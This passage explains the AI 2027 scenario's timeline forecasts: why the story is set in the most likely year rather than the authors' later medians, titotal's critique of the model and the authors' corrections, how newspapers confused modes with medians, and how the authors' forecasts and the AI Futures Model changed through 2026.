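| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |

Lifland therefore wrote a first draft in which AGI arrives in 2027, although he then expected it in 2038. At publication, his median was 2030 for the superhuman coder (SC) and 2031 for AGI. His SC median was later than either method's result, partly because he thought the model might be badly framed and partly because other ways of forecasting mostly gave later dates.

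The story uses Kokotajlo's date because the team meant the scenario to represent his view. One of his co-authors later said that giving one person the final say seemed better than designing the story by committee. The co-author added that the others found 2027 plausible enough to work with, but thought in hindsight that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between their views.

By February 2025, the authors were editing a complete draft. A rewrite would have taken time, and they thought that setting the story a year later would change none of its implications. That is mostly true of its warnings about AI safety but less true of its politics, since the Oversight Committee would then have voted in October 2028, weeks before a US presidential election.

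### How the most likely year can come before the median

In May 2025, Lifland added an appendix to the timelines forecast that lists the most likely year for each method and results from a revised model. The table shows Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods with Lifland's inputs.

| Method and version | Median for the SC | 80% interval | Most likely year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 | 2026 |
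| Time horizon, May 2025 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 | 2027 |
| Benchmark and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 | 2027 |
| Benchmark and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 | 2027 and 2028 about equal |

In April, the most likely year was 2026 under the time horizon method and 2027, the story's year, under the second method. The May revision moved the medians 18 and 15 months later, but 2027 was still at or near the top of both distributions, and it became the most likely year under the time horizon method.

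The medians are later than 2027 because the forecast distributions have long right tails. A superhuman coder could arrive at most a couple of years before 2027 but decades after it.

Suppose a forecaster begins with the probabilities in the middle column below. She then decides there is a 20% chance that a war, a new law or an unforeseen technical obstacle will delay the SC beyond 2031. To make room for this, she reduces all her earlier probabilities by a fifth.

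| Year the SC arrives | First forecast | With a 20% chance of a long delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 14% |
| 2028 | 14% | 11% |
| 2029 | 10% | 8% |
| 2030 | 8% | 6% |
| 2031 | 6% | 5% |
| Later | 32% | 46% |

Her median moves from 2029 to 2031, but her most likely year is still 2027. An adjustment like this can explain how the authors' overall medians could be later than the model's results while 2027 remained their most likely year. The example also shows that the most likely year can still be improbable, since the forecaster puts the odds against 2027 at six to one.

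The authors weren't the only forecasters whose distribution peaked earlier than its median. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI researcher Max Harms compared the scenario with forecasts on two public sites, Metaculus and Manifold. In April 2025, the AGI forecasts on both sites peaked in 2027 or at the very end of it, with a median in 2031.

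### A likely year and a likely story

The scenario's first footnote, as quoted by a commenter on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, describes the story as "something like our mode". The mode is the most likely value, which is clear enough for a single date, but a story contains many events, so "most likely" can mean several things.

Suppose a project has three steps. Each step has a 50% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two months and a 20% chance of taking six, regardless of how long the others take.

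- If a planner goes through the project and picks the most likely length for each step, the total is three months.
- The most likely total is actually four months (22.5%), because any of the three steps could be the one that takes two months.
- The median total is six months.
- The most likely complete path is still the one where every step takes one month. It has a 12.5% chance, and no other path has more than 7.5%.

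A planner could honestly call either three or four months the most likely outcome, and the project would probably take longer than both.

The authors called 2027 their "mode", which one of them later explained referred only to the most likely year for the superhuman coder (SC) to arrive. They wrote the events one step at a time, asking what seemed most plausible next. Adding up typical steps can give a shorter total than the median for the whole sequence. In the takeoff forecast, the medians for the three steps add up to nine months, the length used in the story, while the simulation's median for the whole takeoff was thirteen months.

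Choosing the most likely next event doesn't always produce the most likely path either. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the government leaves AI companies alone, after which five outcomes are equally likely, and a 40% chance that it takes control, after which one outcome is 90% likely. A writer who always picks the likelier event would have the government stay out, and the resulting story would have a 12% chance of happening. A story in which the government takes control and the 90% outcome follows would have a 36% chance.

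Which outcome is most likely also depends on how finely the writer divides up the possibilities. One author gave the example of an AI's goals. If every specific set of bad goals counts separately, the most likely single possibility might be that the AI has the goals its makers intended. The authors thought bad goals were more likely overall, so they first decided that the AI would have bad goals and then picked one of the likelier sets.

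Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to make the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but working through specific events is useful even when each one is improbable. For the biggest questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and whether the government would get involved, the team tried to choose what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in many details they knew were unlikely.

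They also tried not to choose the most likely event every time, because that would leave out surprises. Lifland's example was an extraordinary event that has only a 3% chance of happening each month, but a 63% chance of happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027. He thought the authors probably should have included more such events, although critics could then have called each one far-fetched.

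Harms made a similar criticism. He compared the step-by-step method to the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine each stage going normally. Tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could delay AI by more than a lucky hardware breakthrough could speed it up. Harms recognized that the authors couldn't easily fix this, because any particular disruption they added would be unlikely.

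The authors started from Kokotajlo's median, which in principle already allowed for delays, and wrote events that would fit it. They didn't get 2027 by adding up a series of steps, so the planning fallacy explains why the story is so smooth but not why it is set in that year.

### The chance of both an early start and a fast takeoff

The story needs an SC to arrive early and superintelligence (ASI) to follow quickly. The chance of both is

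P(SC by the end of 2027) × P(ASI within a year of the SC, given an SC by the end of 2027)

Suppose a forecaster gives the first a 40% chance, which would fit a median in 2028. For the second, the takeoff forecast's median of thirteen months implies a little less than 50%. Rounding up to 50% gives 0.4 × 0.5, or a 20% chance of both. A forecaster with a later median might give the SC only a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which would make the chance of both about 12%. The story's own dates are less likely still, because they put the SC in March and ASI nine months later.

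Multiplying the two numbers is correct because the takeoff forecast already assumes an SC in 2027. Using the chance of a fast takeoff averaged over all possible SC dates would be a mistake unless takeoff speed were independent of when the SC arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it wasn't, and that a later SC would probably mean a slower takeoff.

For example, suppose the chance of ASI within a year is 50% if the SC arrives by the end of 2027 and 20% if it arrives later. The average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32%. Multiplying this average by 40% gives about 13%, instead of the correct 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

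The 20% is only an illustration, but it agrees with how Alexander described the scenario when it came out. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance that events move at least that quickly. He also said that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while his mode was still 2027.

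### Was it a good choice?

A story set in the most likely year is easier to write and to argue with. A forecaster's median is later than that year partly because she allows for many possible delays, most of which won't happen. A builder might describe a renovation as four months of work but promise to finish in six, without knowing what will go wrong. To set the scenario in 2030, the authors would have had to slow progress throughout or choose a particular delay, and readers might then have argued about the delay instead of about what happens when AI automates AI research.

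A scenario with an early date is also useful for planning. If superintelligence might arrive within three years, governments and companies need to prepare for that even if it will probably take longer, because an early arrival leaves them the least time. A one in five chance of losing control of the world's most powerful technology would justify a great deal of preparation.

The co-author who defended the choice thought using the mode was fine if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. By the calculation above, an early SC followed by a fast takeoff falls within that range for a forecaster with a median in 2028, but perhaps not for one with Lifland's median.

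The authors did less well on openness. In the introduction they call the scenario "our best guess" and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, so a reader could easily assume they expected superintelligence in 2027. The footnote says their medians were "somewhat longer" but gives no dates. Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians for the superhuman coder were in the timelines forecast, while Kokotajlo's was in Alexander's blog post and in interviews. Harms wished the authors had warned readers more visibly that the story would probably look too fast in hindsight.

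The title made the problem worse, because the year is what people remember. The authors chose it after surveying people about possible names. Kokotajlo's first choice was *What 2027 Looks Like*, after his 2021 scenario, and his third was *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better than the title they chose. One critic thought the title attracted attention but would hurt the scenario's credibility once 2027 came. Another worried that most people can't use a 10% chance of disaster, and would either assume the disaster won't happen or expect it to.

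When a reader suggested renaming the scenario, the team replied that this seemed to have large drawbacks as a way to draw attention to a point it had made from the start. It preferred to explain its forecasts in a blog post and publish more scenarios with different dates.

The 2027 date may yet harm the authors less than these critics feared. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. But that doesn't settle whether the authors presented their views clearly in April 2025, when none of them thought a 2027 arrival was probable.

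### How newspapers compared the wrong dates

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on social media that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. He added that the authors' timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published. On 22 November, AI Futures Project added its note about the most likely year and the later medians to the scenario's foreword. In December, it added Lifland's 2030 median for the SC to the box that explains the story's date.

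This didn't prevent the confusion. After the authors published a new model at the end of December, several newspapers reported that they had postponed their predictions. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Irish Examiner*'s version, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, but a reader who saw only the headline would have missed this.

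In its January 2026 correction, AI Futures Project identified three mistakes:

- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with the new model's result for median inputs. The *Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
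- The same four newspapers treated the dates on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site was using Lifland's inputs and explained this in its top left corner.

Comparing an old mode (the most likely year) with a new median makes the change look much bigger. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and his mode from 2027 to 2029. Comparing his old mode with his new median gives about three and a half years. For Lifland, the same mistake turns a change of about three and a half years into one of more than seven.

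The authors called the comparison wrong "but tricky" and accepted part of the blame, because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new most likely years very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default and published a table with both kinds of date for each author. One reader of the table still mixed up the two, comparing the median for a superhuman coder with the most likely year for AGI and asking why the authors expected the coder to arrive after AGI.

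## What did critics find wrong with the timelines model, and what did the authors concede?

The most detailed criticism of the timelines model was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes online as titotal. He had meant to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept gaining readers, so he worked through the roughly 300 lines of code behind the timelines forecast. He doubted some of the numbers Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen, but his main complaint was about the model's structure.

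Lifland checked a draft for factual errors and immediately conceded several points. The full answer, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December 2025. It disputes most of the critique but discloses a programming error that caused one of the problems titotal had found. The error had made the median date for a superhuman coder (SC) about nine months too early.

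### A curve that reaches infinity

Under the forecast's superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast describes this growth in one sentence and gives no equation, so titotal worked one out.

Call the starting horizon H0, the first doubling time T0 and the reduction α (here 0.1). The first *n* doublings take

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

This is the same geometric sum that gives 29 months for Jurkovic's ten doublings. Rearranging it gives the number of doublings by time *t*:

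n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α)

Since the horizon after *n* doublings is H0 × 2ⁿ, it follows that

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the forecast's central values, the exponent is about −6.6 and the bracket is 1 − t/45, with *t* in months. As *t* approaches 45, the bracket shrinks toward zero, so raising it to a negative power gives an ever larger number. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon is about 24 hours after 22.5 months, five working years after 36 months and nine million working years after 44. At 45 months, in December 2028, it is infinite. After that, the formula no longer gives a meaningful horizon, and titotal got a complex number when trying it for 2030.

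The horizon becomes infinite at T0/α, which doesn't include the starting horizon. A Reddit user had already seen the effect of this after changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Lowering the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would take more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve, they delay Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months, because all 52 doublings needed to reach it fit within the curve's 45-month limit. The superexponential runs therefore kept the forecast's peak in 2026, while the other runs moved the median later.

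The threshold matters almost as little. Lifland's upper estimate of 1,200 years is 120 times his median, but the curve reaches it only four months after reaching the median. Near the end, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. In a later comment, titotal asked what could cause such a jump, since a company's chips, data and staff barely change in five weeks and the model counts AI's help with research separately.

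Lifland had answered the nanosecond test in an appendix to his forecast with Jurkovic. He argued that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the probability of superexponential growth. The reasons for expecting such growth mostly concern long tasks, so they are much weaker for an AI that can barely do anything.

AI Futures Project added that a much shorter starting horizon needs a longer first doubling time too, because if doublings get faster as the horizon grows, they must be slower when it is shorter. The whole curve should shift right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. Then an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

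That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, which applied the model to a world its authors never meant it to describe. But it doesn't address the uncertainty about the threshold. An AI's present horizon is roughly known, but nobody knows how long a task a superhuman coder must handle, and on this curve, getting that length wrong by a factor of 100 barely changes the forecast.

### How good is the case for superexponential growth?

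titotal also objected that every superexponential run used exactly 10%, with no uncertainty. The limit of 45 months would be 90 months with a 5% reduction and 22.5 months with 20%, so the choice matters a great deal. Lifland made the figure uncertain in his May 2025 revision, and the median moved by only one month. Errors in both directions widen a forecast much more than they shift its middle.

The starting horizon had no uncertainty either. AI Futures Project thought that adding some would be reasonable but would have little effect.

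The arguments for the superexponential curve were a bigger problem. One, in a footnote, was that companies used to wait longer before releasing a new AI. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after the end of pre-training, and Grok 3 after one month. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that correcting for this would make growth look more superexponential. titotal showed that it would probably do the opposite. Dating each AI from when the company finished it moves older ones back further than newer ones, so recent progress is spread over more time and looks slower. The authors withdrew the argument.

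Another argument was that horizons had been doubling faster since 2024. titotal replied that this might be a temporary burst, or a one-time shift to a faster but constant rate. AI Futures Project agreed that the recent data were weak evidence and said it relied more on conceptual arguments.

The main conceptual argument was that a two-month project requires few skills that a one-month project doesn't. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, because they learn from examples, and there are plenty of tutorials for short tasks but few for long ones. An amateur might get through a week's job by copying code from tutorials, but a year's job needs someone with years of experience.

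The authors' position on infinite horizons changed the most. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that even a superhuman AI would have one. By December, AI Futures Project thought it probably would. The project had added two conditions to the definition of a horizon: an AI must finish a task at least as fast as a human and use no more than a fair share of the company's computing power. A longer task therefore gives the AI more time and computing power. Its success rate might then rise with task length, or fall but level off above 80%. Either would make its 80% horizon infinite.

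Lifland illustrated this with human coders who work 100 times faster than normal. In the time allowed for a task, such a coder could make 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one will succeed 87% of the time.

But the coder must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy when tests can check a program, but hard for the vague, years-long projects the argument is about. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, it could grow at a steady rate for years before its growth speeds up.

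Lifland's own intuition was that the difficulty of each doubling falls faster at longer task lengths. He estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. By these estimates, a constant 10% is too high for the shorter tasks and too low for the longer ones. He tried other formulas but found no equally simple one that fitted better, so the next model kept the same form, with a median of 8%.

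The two sides ended up further apart than they began. titotal saw no justification for giving this superexponential curve 40% of the probability. AI Futures Project conceded that its reasoning in April had been underdeveloped, but then said it should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. Accepting titotal's objection doesn't rule out 2027, though. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes a comment in which Lifland said that his revised model still gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 without any superexponential growth of this kind.

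### The error in the speedup formula

Every run also includes intermediate speedups, so even the "exponential" ones accelerate in calendar time. AI Futures Project later clarified the label.

titotal tested the speedup formula by running it backwards. Nothing special happened in 2025, so a formula that describes how AI's help grows should also give sensible answers for earlier years. Instead it gave a multiplier of around 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had been making research slower. By this calculation, progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

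titotal concluded that the authors had picked a bad equation without understanding what it implied. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland had intended a different equation and made a mistake in the code. If *x* is the share of the work toward a superhuman coder that is already done, the two versions are:

- In the code: multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ˣ
- As intended: multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ˣ

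Both formulas for the multiplier start at 1.1 and end at Lifland's 8.5. The first makes the whole multiplier grow exponentially, while the second applies exponential growth only to the part above 1, which is the part AI contributes. Halfway along, the first gives 3.06 and the second 1.87. The second also never drops below 1, however far back it is extended.

The explanation is plausible because the code stored each multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which would be odd for the first formula. AI Futures Project also uses the "minus one" form in a simple model it published in 2026. But Lifland accepted that the mistake was easy to catch and that he should have caught it.

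The correction matters because most of the work happens while the multiplier is still fairly low. With median inputs, Lifland's sixteen doublings take 24 months instead of 19 on the superexponential curve, and 47 instead of 38 at a constant doubling time. In his full simulation, the median moved by about nine months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced this model, puts full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it predicts less help from AI before then.

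AI Futures Project also checked the intended formula against six people's estimates of how much past AIs had sped up research, and the formula came reasonably close to their average. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three of the project's trainees, so the check shows little more than that the formula agrees with the group's own beliefs.

### Which curve fits the past?

The same error had made the model fit METR's data poorly. When titotal extended the curves backwards with the speedups included, the superexponential curve missed the past horizons badly and the exponential curve did somewhat better. With the corrected formula, AI Futures Project found that the superexponential curve fitted well and the exponential curve missed the three earliest AIs. It admitted the good fit was partly luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

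titotal's own calculations support the authors here. He fitted the superexponential formula to METR's data without any speedups, and the best fit had a first doubling time of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4%. Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed 4.5 months and 10%.

But he also showed that a good fit proves little, by inventing another curve with three adjustable parameters that matched the data equally well. The superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a horizon of only a few months. METR had tested just 11 AIs, and titotal counted at least nine parameters in the first method alone, which gives a modeller enough freedom to get almost any date. When a commenter suggested that the authors had tuned the numbers to match their intuitions, Lifland said he had tried not to but probably had to some extent. He agreed that having so many free parameters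 was a reason to distrust the forecast.

To show how wide the choice was, titotal drew six curves. Each came with a plausible argument about which data to trust, though he endorsed none of the curves.

| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs and speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
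| Constant doubling time at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| titotal's alternative curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on its own blog.

Faisal reported a working week for the best AIs of November 2026, which narrows the choice of curve. The two fastest curves were much too steep, since they had passed a month and a half by the middle of that year. METR's long-term trend was too slow and would have reached only about seven hours. The second curve's failure is stronger evidence against the speedups than against superexponential growth, because the same kind of curve without speedups gives about the right length.

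### The benchmark that the second method didn't need

Lifland preferred the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, but titotal thought it was in many ways worse than the first.

The early part of an S-shaped curve can't show where it will level off, so the forecasters had to guess the benchmark's maximum score, and they chose about 2. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the AIs of early 2025 were already close to it. The forecasters reported that changing the maximum made little difference, but they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25. Those are all above the target score of 1.5, and with a maximum below the target, such as 1.4, no AI would ever reach it.

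AI Futures Project defended the guess by saying it accounted for METR's estimates and the scores people had already achieved. That seems right, since a few human attempts had beaten 1.5, which ruled out a maximum of 1.4.

titotal's next discovery was more awkward. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve at all. The curve put the date between early 2026 and early 2027, but each forecaster typed in a different range, and Jurkovic's was most concentrated in the second half of 2025. titotal at first accused the authors of leaving this out of the write-up, then found the ranges in a table and apologised. AI Futures Project said that forecasters should adjust a fitted curve when they know something it leaves out, and it reworded the passage to make the adjustment clear.

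The dates also had no connection to the time horizon trend, even though the next step of the method relies on it. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that an AI would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours when it matched the best humans on RE-Bench. Starting from 15 minutes and doubling every 4.5 months, the trend reaches that length in mid-2026. Jurkovic's median date for RE-Bench was about half a year earlier, and Lifland's was a few months later.

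AI Futures Project replied that the horizons weren't quite comparable, because the second method times top experts and METR timed less expert people. It thought the difference might be a factor of five. The conflict would remain even then, since the trend would take another ten months and both forecasters' dates would be too early.

From that point on, the model used a doubling time of about three months, even in the runs that had started at 4.5 months and were supposed to stay constant. The authors had lowered the figure partly to allow for superexponential growth and then applied it to every run. AI Futures Project agreed that this wasn't ideal but thought the effect was small. With Lifland's medians, the lower figure shortens the first gap by seven or eight months of research at the 2024 pace, and by less in calendar time.

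titotal asked why the model included RE-Bench at all, when it could have started from METR's data in 2025. AI Futures Project basically agreed. The authors had designed an early version of the method before METR published its time horizons, and they ran out of time to rebuild it. They left RE-Bench out of the next model.

### A graph that didn't come from the model

titotal also examined the graph of rising time horizons in *AI 2027*. He noticed that the caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. Lifland confirmed that the curve didn't come from the simulation and was only meant to give a rough idea.

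The graph mattered because the authors had used it as evidence. When OpenAI's new models landed near the curve, Alexander wrote that this seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo called it consistent with the "controversial superexponential prediction" but warned that it was much too early to tell.

Months later, the authors also found that their code had mistakenly made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. AI Futures Project compared the curve with simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The curve was at the edge of the simulated results, with much higher horizons than the simulations in 2025 and similar ones by the start of 2027.

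AI Futures Project apologised, but argued that the mistake had weakened its own case. A typical simulation has lower horizons in 2025, so the new models would have looked further ahead of schedule. That argument holds for the pace of progress, but it doesn't support the claim about superexponential growth. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the new results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, not about whether the doublings were getting faster.

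### What the authors accepted

| Objection | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The speedup formula gives impossible values for the past | Accepted | Median nine months later |
| The argument from release delays points the wrong way | Accepted | Argument withdrawn |
| The 10% reduction has no uncertainty | Accepted | Uncertainty added in May 2025 |
| RE-Bench serves no purpose in the model | Accepted | Left out of the next model |
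| The public graph doesn't show a typical simulation | Partly accepted | Graph revised, importance disputed |
| The curves fit METR's past data badly | Partly accepted | Blamed mainly on the speedup error |
| The estimate for large codebases ignores superexponential growth | Partly accepted ("might be true") | Separate gap estimates dropped |
| The model has too many parameters | Partly accepted | Simplicity welcome, but important factors stay in |
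| Superexponential growth gets too much weight | Rejected | Authors would now give it more |
| The date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon | Rejected | Users should move the whole curve |
| Forecasters shouldn't adjust fitted curves by judgement | Rejected | Wording clarified |
| The write-up misrepresents the code | Rejected | Several passages clarified |

AI Futures Project calculated that applying all the corrections to the first method moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 dropped from about 55% to about 30%.

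Nine of those 27 months came from the speedup error and 18 from Lifland's May revision, which he credited to another critic, Peter Johnson. Johnson and titotal each received $500 from the project. The largest change in the revision, a better treatment of diminishing returns, accounted for 13 months. The April model had assumed that a given increase in research speed always brings the same increase in progress. In the revised version, each step of progress requires doubling all the research done so far, so AI's help speeds up progress less.

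The superexponential curve got most of the attention, but revising it changed the forecast by only about six months. Lifland had made superexponential growth less likely at the start of a simulation and more likely at longer horizons. titotal found this odd, since about 90% of the runs could now become superexponential eventually, but it matches Lifland's view that such growth starts late. The effect is small because the authors kept the curve. With median inputs and the corrected speedups, replacing it with a constant doubling time would delay Lifland's threshold by almost two years.

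### Other reviewers

Mowshowitz went through titotal's critique point by point in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. He agreed that the model needed more uncertainty throughout, but pointed out that this makes very early dates more likely as well as late ones. He also agreed that the speedup formula had a problem. He thought titotal went too far in demanding that the superexponential curve match old data, because superexponential growth may only be starting. In his view, the objections changed the dates but did not undermine the basic argument.

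Mowshowitz was more worried than titotal about the thresholds. Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates differ by a factor of 80 in the first method, but in the second they give the same estimate for the first milestone, about two weeks of work. Mowshowitz wanted to know how both could be true. The second method counts other difficulties separately, which partly explains the discrepancy, but the forecast never shows that the two sets of numbers are consistent.

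FutureSearch did not object to the model's structure. Schwarz called the second method "clever" and treated its RE-Bench date, which titotal found pointless, as a point of rough agreement. FutureSearch also used the public code to test different assumptions, but this changed the inputs and left the faulty speedup formula in place. That may be why titotal, who ran the formula backwards, exposed the fault and FutureSearch did not.

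*The practical value of flawed models* defends the use of imperfect forecasts. Its writer had also looked at the code before titotal's critique appeared. The superexponential option seemed suspicious, so the writer set its probability to about zero, but missed many of the other problems.

A reviewer on LessWrong distrusted the second method's list of gaps between benchmarks and real work, because people have often found more gaps once AIs closed the ones they had listed. The forecast includes an allowance for overlooked gaps, but Lifland's median for it is only 5.5 months.

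The same reviewer thought the model's funding assumptions were too optimistic, even with slower growth in computing power from 2029. The reviewer expected investors to stop funding unprofitable companies well before then, so a company that narrowly missed the goal in 2027 might not reach it until the mid-2030s. Lifland replied that the figures for later years were quick guesses with little effect on the median, and that an AI so close to the goal would earn enough to keep investment going. So far, the leading companies' revenue has kept up with Dean's compute forecast, which supports Lifland's view.

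## How have the authors' models and dates changed since publication?

For nine months after publication, the authors moved their dates later. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. They then moved their dates earlier, and by November 2026 both thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, as it does in the scenario.

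The forecasts are hard to compare because the authors changed milestones. Since December 2025 they have mostly forecast the *Automated Coder* (AC), an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AC is somewhat less capable than the superhuman coder (SC). They also now call AGI *TED-AI*, for top-expert-dominating AI.

In the table, "model" means the result of a simulation using that forecaster's inputs, and "overall" means the forecaster's view after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

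| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kind of median | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Model (time horizon method) | – | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | SC | Overall | – | 2030 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | Overall | 2028 | 2031 |
| May 2025 | SC | Model (time horizon method) | – | February 2029 |
| July and August 2025 | TED-AI | Overall | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| December 2025 | AC | Model | 2029 | Late 2030 |
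| December 2025 | AC | Overall | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | Overall | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Overall | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Overall | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Overall | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

(The overall AC medians for December come from the authors' April 2026 update. Their December announcement gave slightly later ones, 2030 and mid-2032.)

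### May 2025: a speedup that wears off

In May 2025, Lifland moved his two median dates for a superhuman coder later, by 18 and 15 months. He did this mainly because he allowed for diminishing returns to research, which make a one-time speedup from AI wear off.

Research gets harder as it goes on, and progress has stayed steady partly because companies keep adding staff and chips. Suppose a field has done 100 units of research, will do 50 more next year, and increases its yearly output by 50% each year after that. Its total then grows by 50% a year. If AI makes each year's output twice what it would have been, the total grows by 100% in the first year, 75% in the second, 64% in the third and 59% in the fourth, then continues to fall toward 50%. The speedup lasts only if the AI keeps improving.

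In July, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. AI Futures Project attributes the change to the corrections and to evidence that AI tools slow programmers down ("downlift"). In August, Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029, around the time he talked with Greenblatt about timelines.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the authors replaced their separate timelines and takeoff models with the AI Futures Model, which covers the period from the present to superintelligence in one simulation. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company triples its training compute and also finds algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold.

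The simulation repeats a loop:

1. Human programmers and AI agents write code. The model adds their work together to get the company's total coding labour.
2. The company uses this labour and its chips to run experiments. Extra code helps less and less if the number of chips stays the same.
3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. What it learns makes the software more efficient, though each improvement takes more research than the last.
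5. More efficient software and more training compute produce a better AI, which can do more of the coding and has better research taste.

The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires. It still uses METR's time horizon trend for this, but plots the horizon against effective compute instead of calendar date. A forecaster guesses what time horizon an AC would have, and the model finds the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. If companies buy chips more slowly, effective compute grows more slowly and the AC arrives later. The old time horizon method needed separate adjustments for such slowdowns.

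This link still has the same two weaknesses. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, and the forecasters have to choose a curve for the horizon's growth. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave an AC in 2029. Switching to a plain exponential curve moved the date to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling about every four months, as it had recently.

After the automated coder (AC) arrives, the time horizon no longer matters. The step to a superhuman AI researcher depends on how good the AC's research taste is at that point, how fast it improves, and how much fully automated coding speeds up research when chips are limited. From there to superintelligence, most of the acceleration must come from better research taste.

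### Why coding automation moved back by three to five years

With Lifland's median inputs, the time horizon method of April 2025 gave an SC in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The AI Futures Model gave December 2031. The authors explained the larger difference, of about five years, roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before the SC arrives | 2 years |
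| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Limited computing power for experiments holds back research | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The two-year delay in the top row includes the effects of the treatment of diminishing returns and the coding error in the speedup formula. Lifland had already dealt with diminishing returns in May, so this delay overlaps with the earlier one and the two shouldn't be added.

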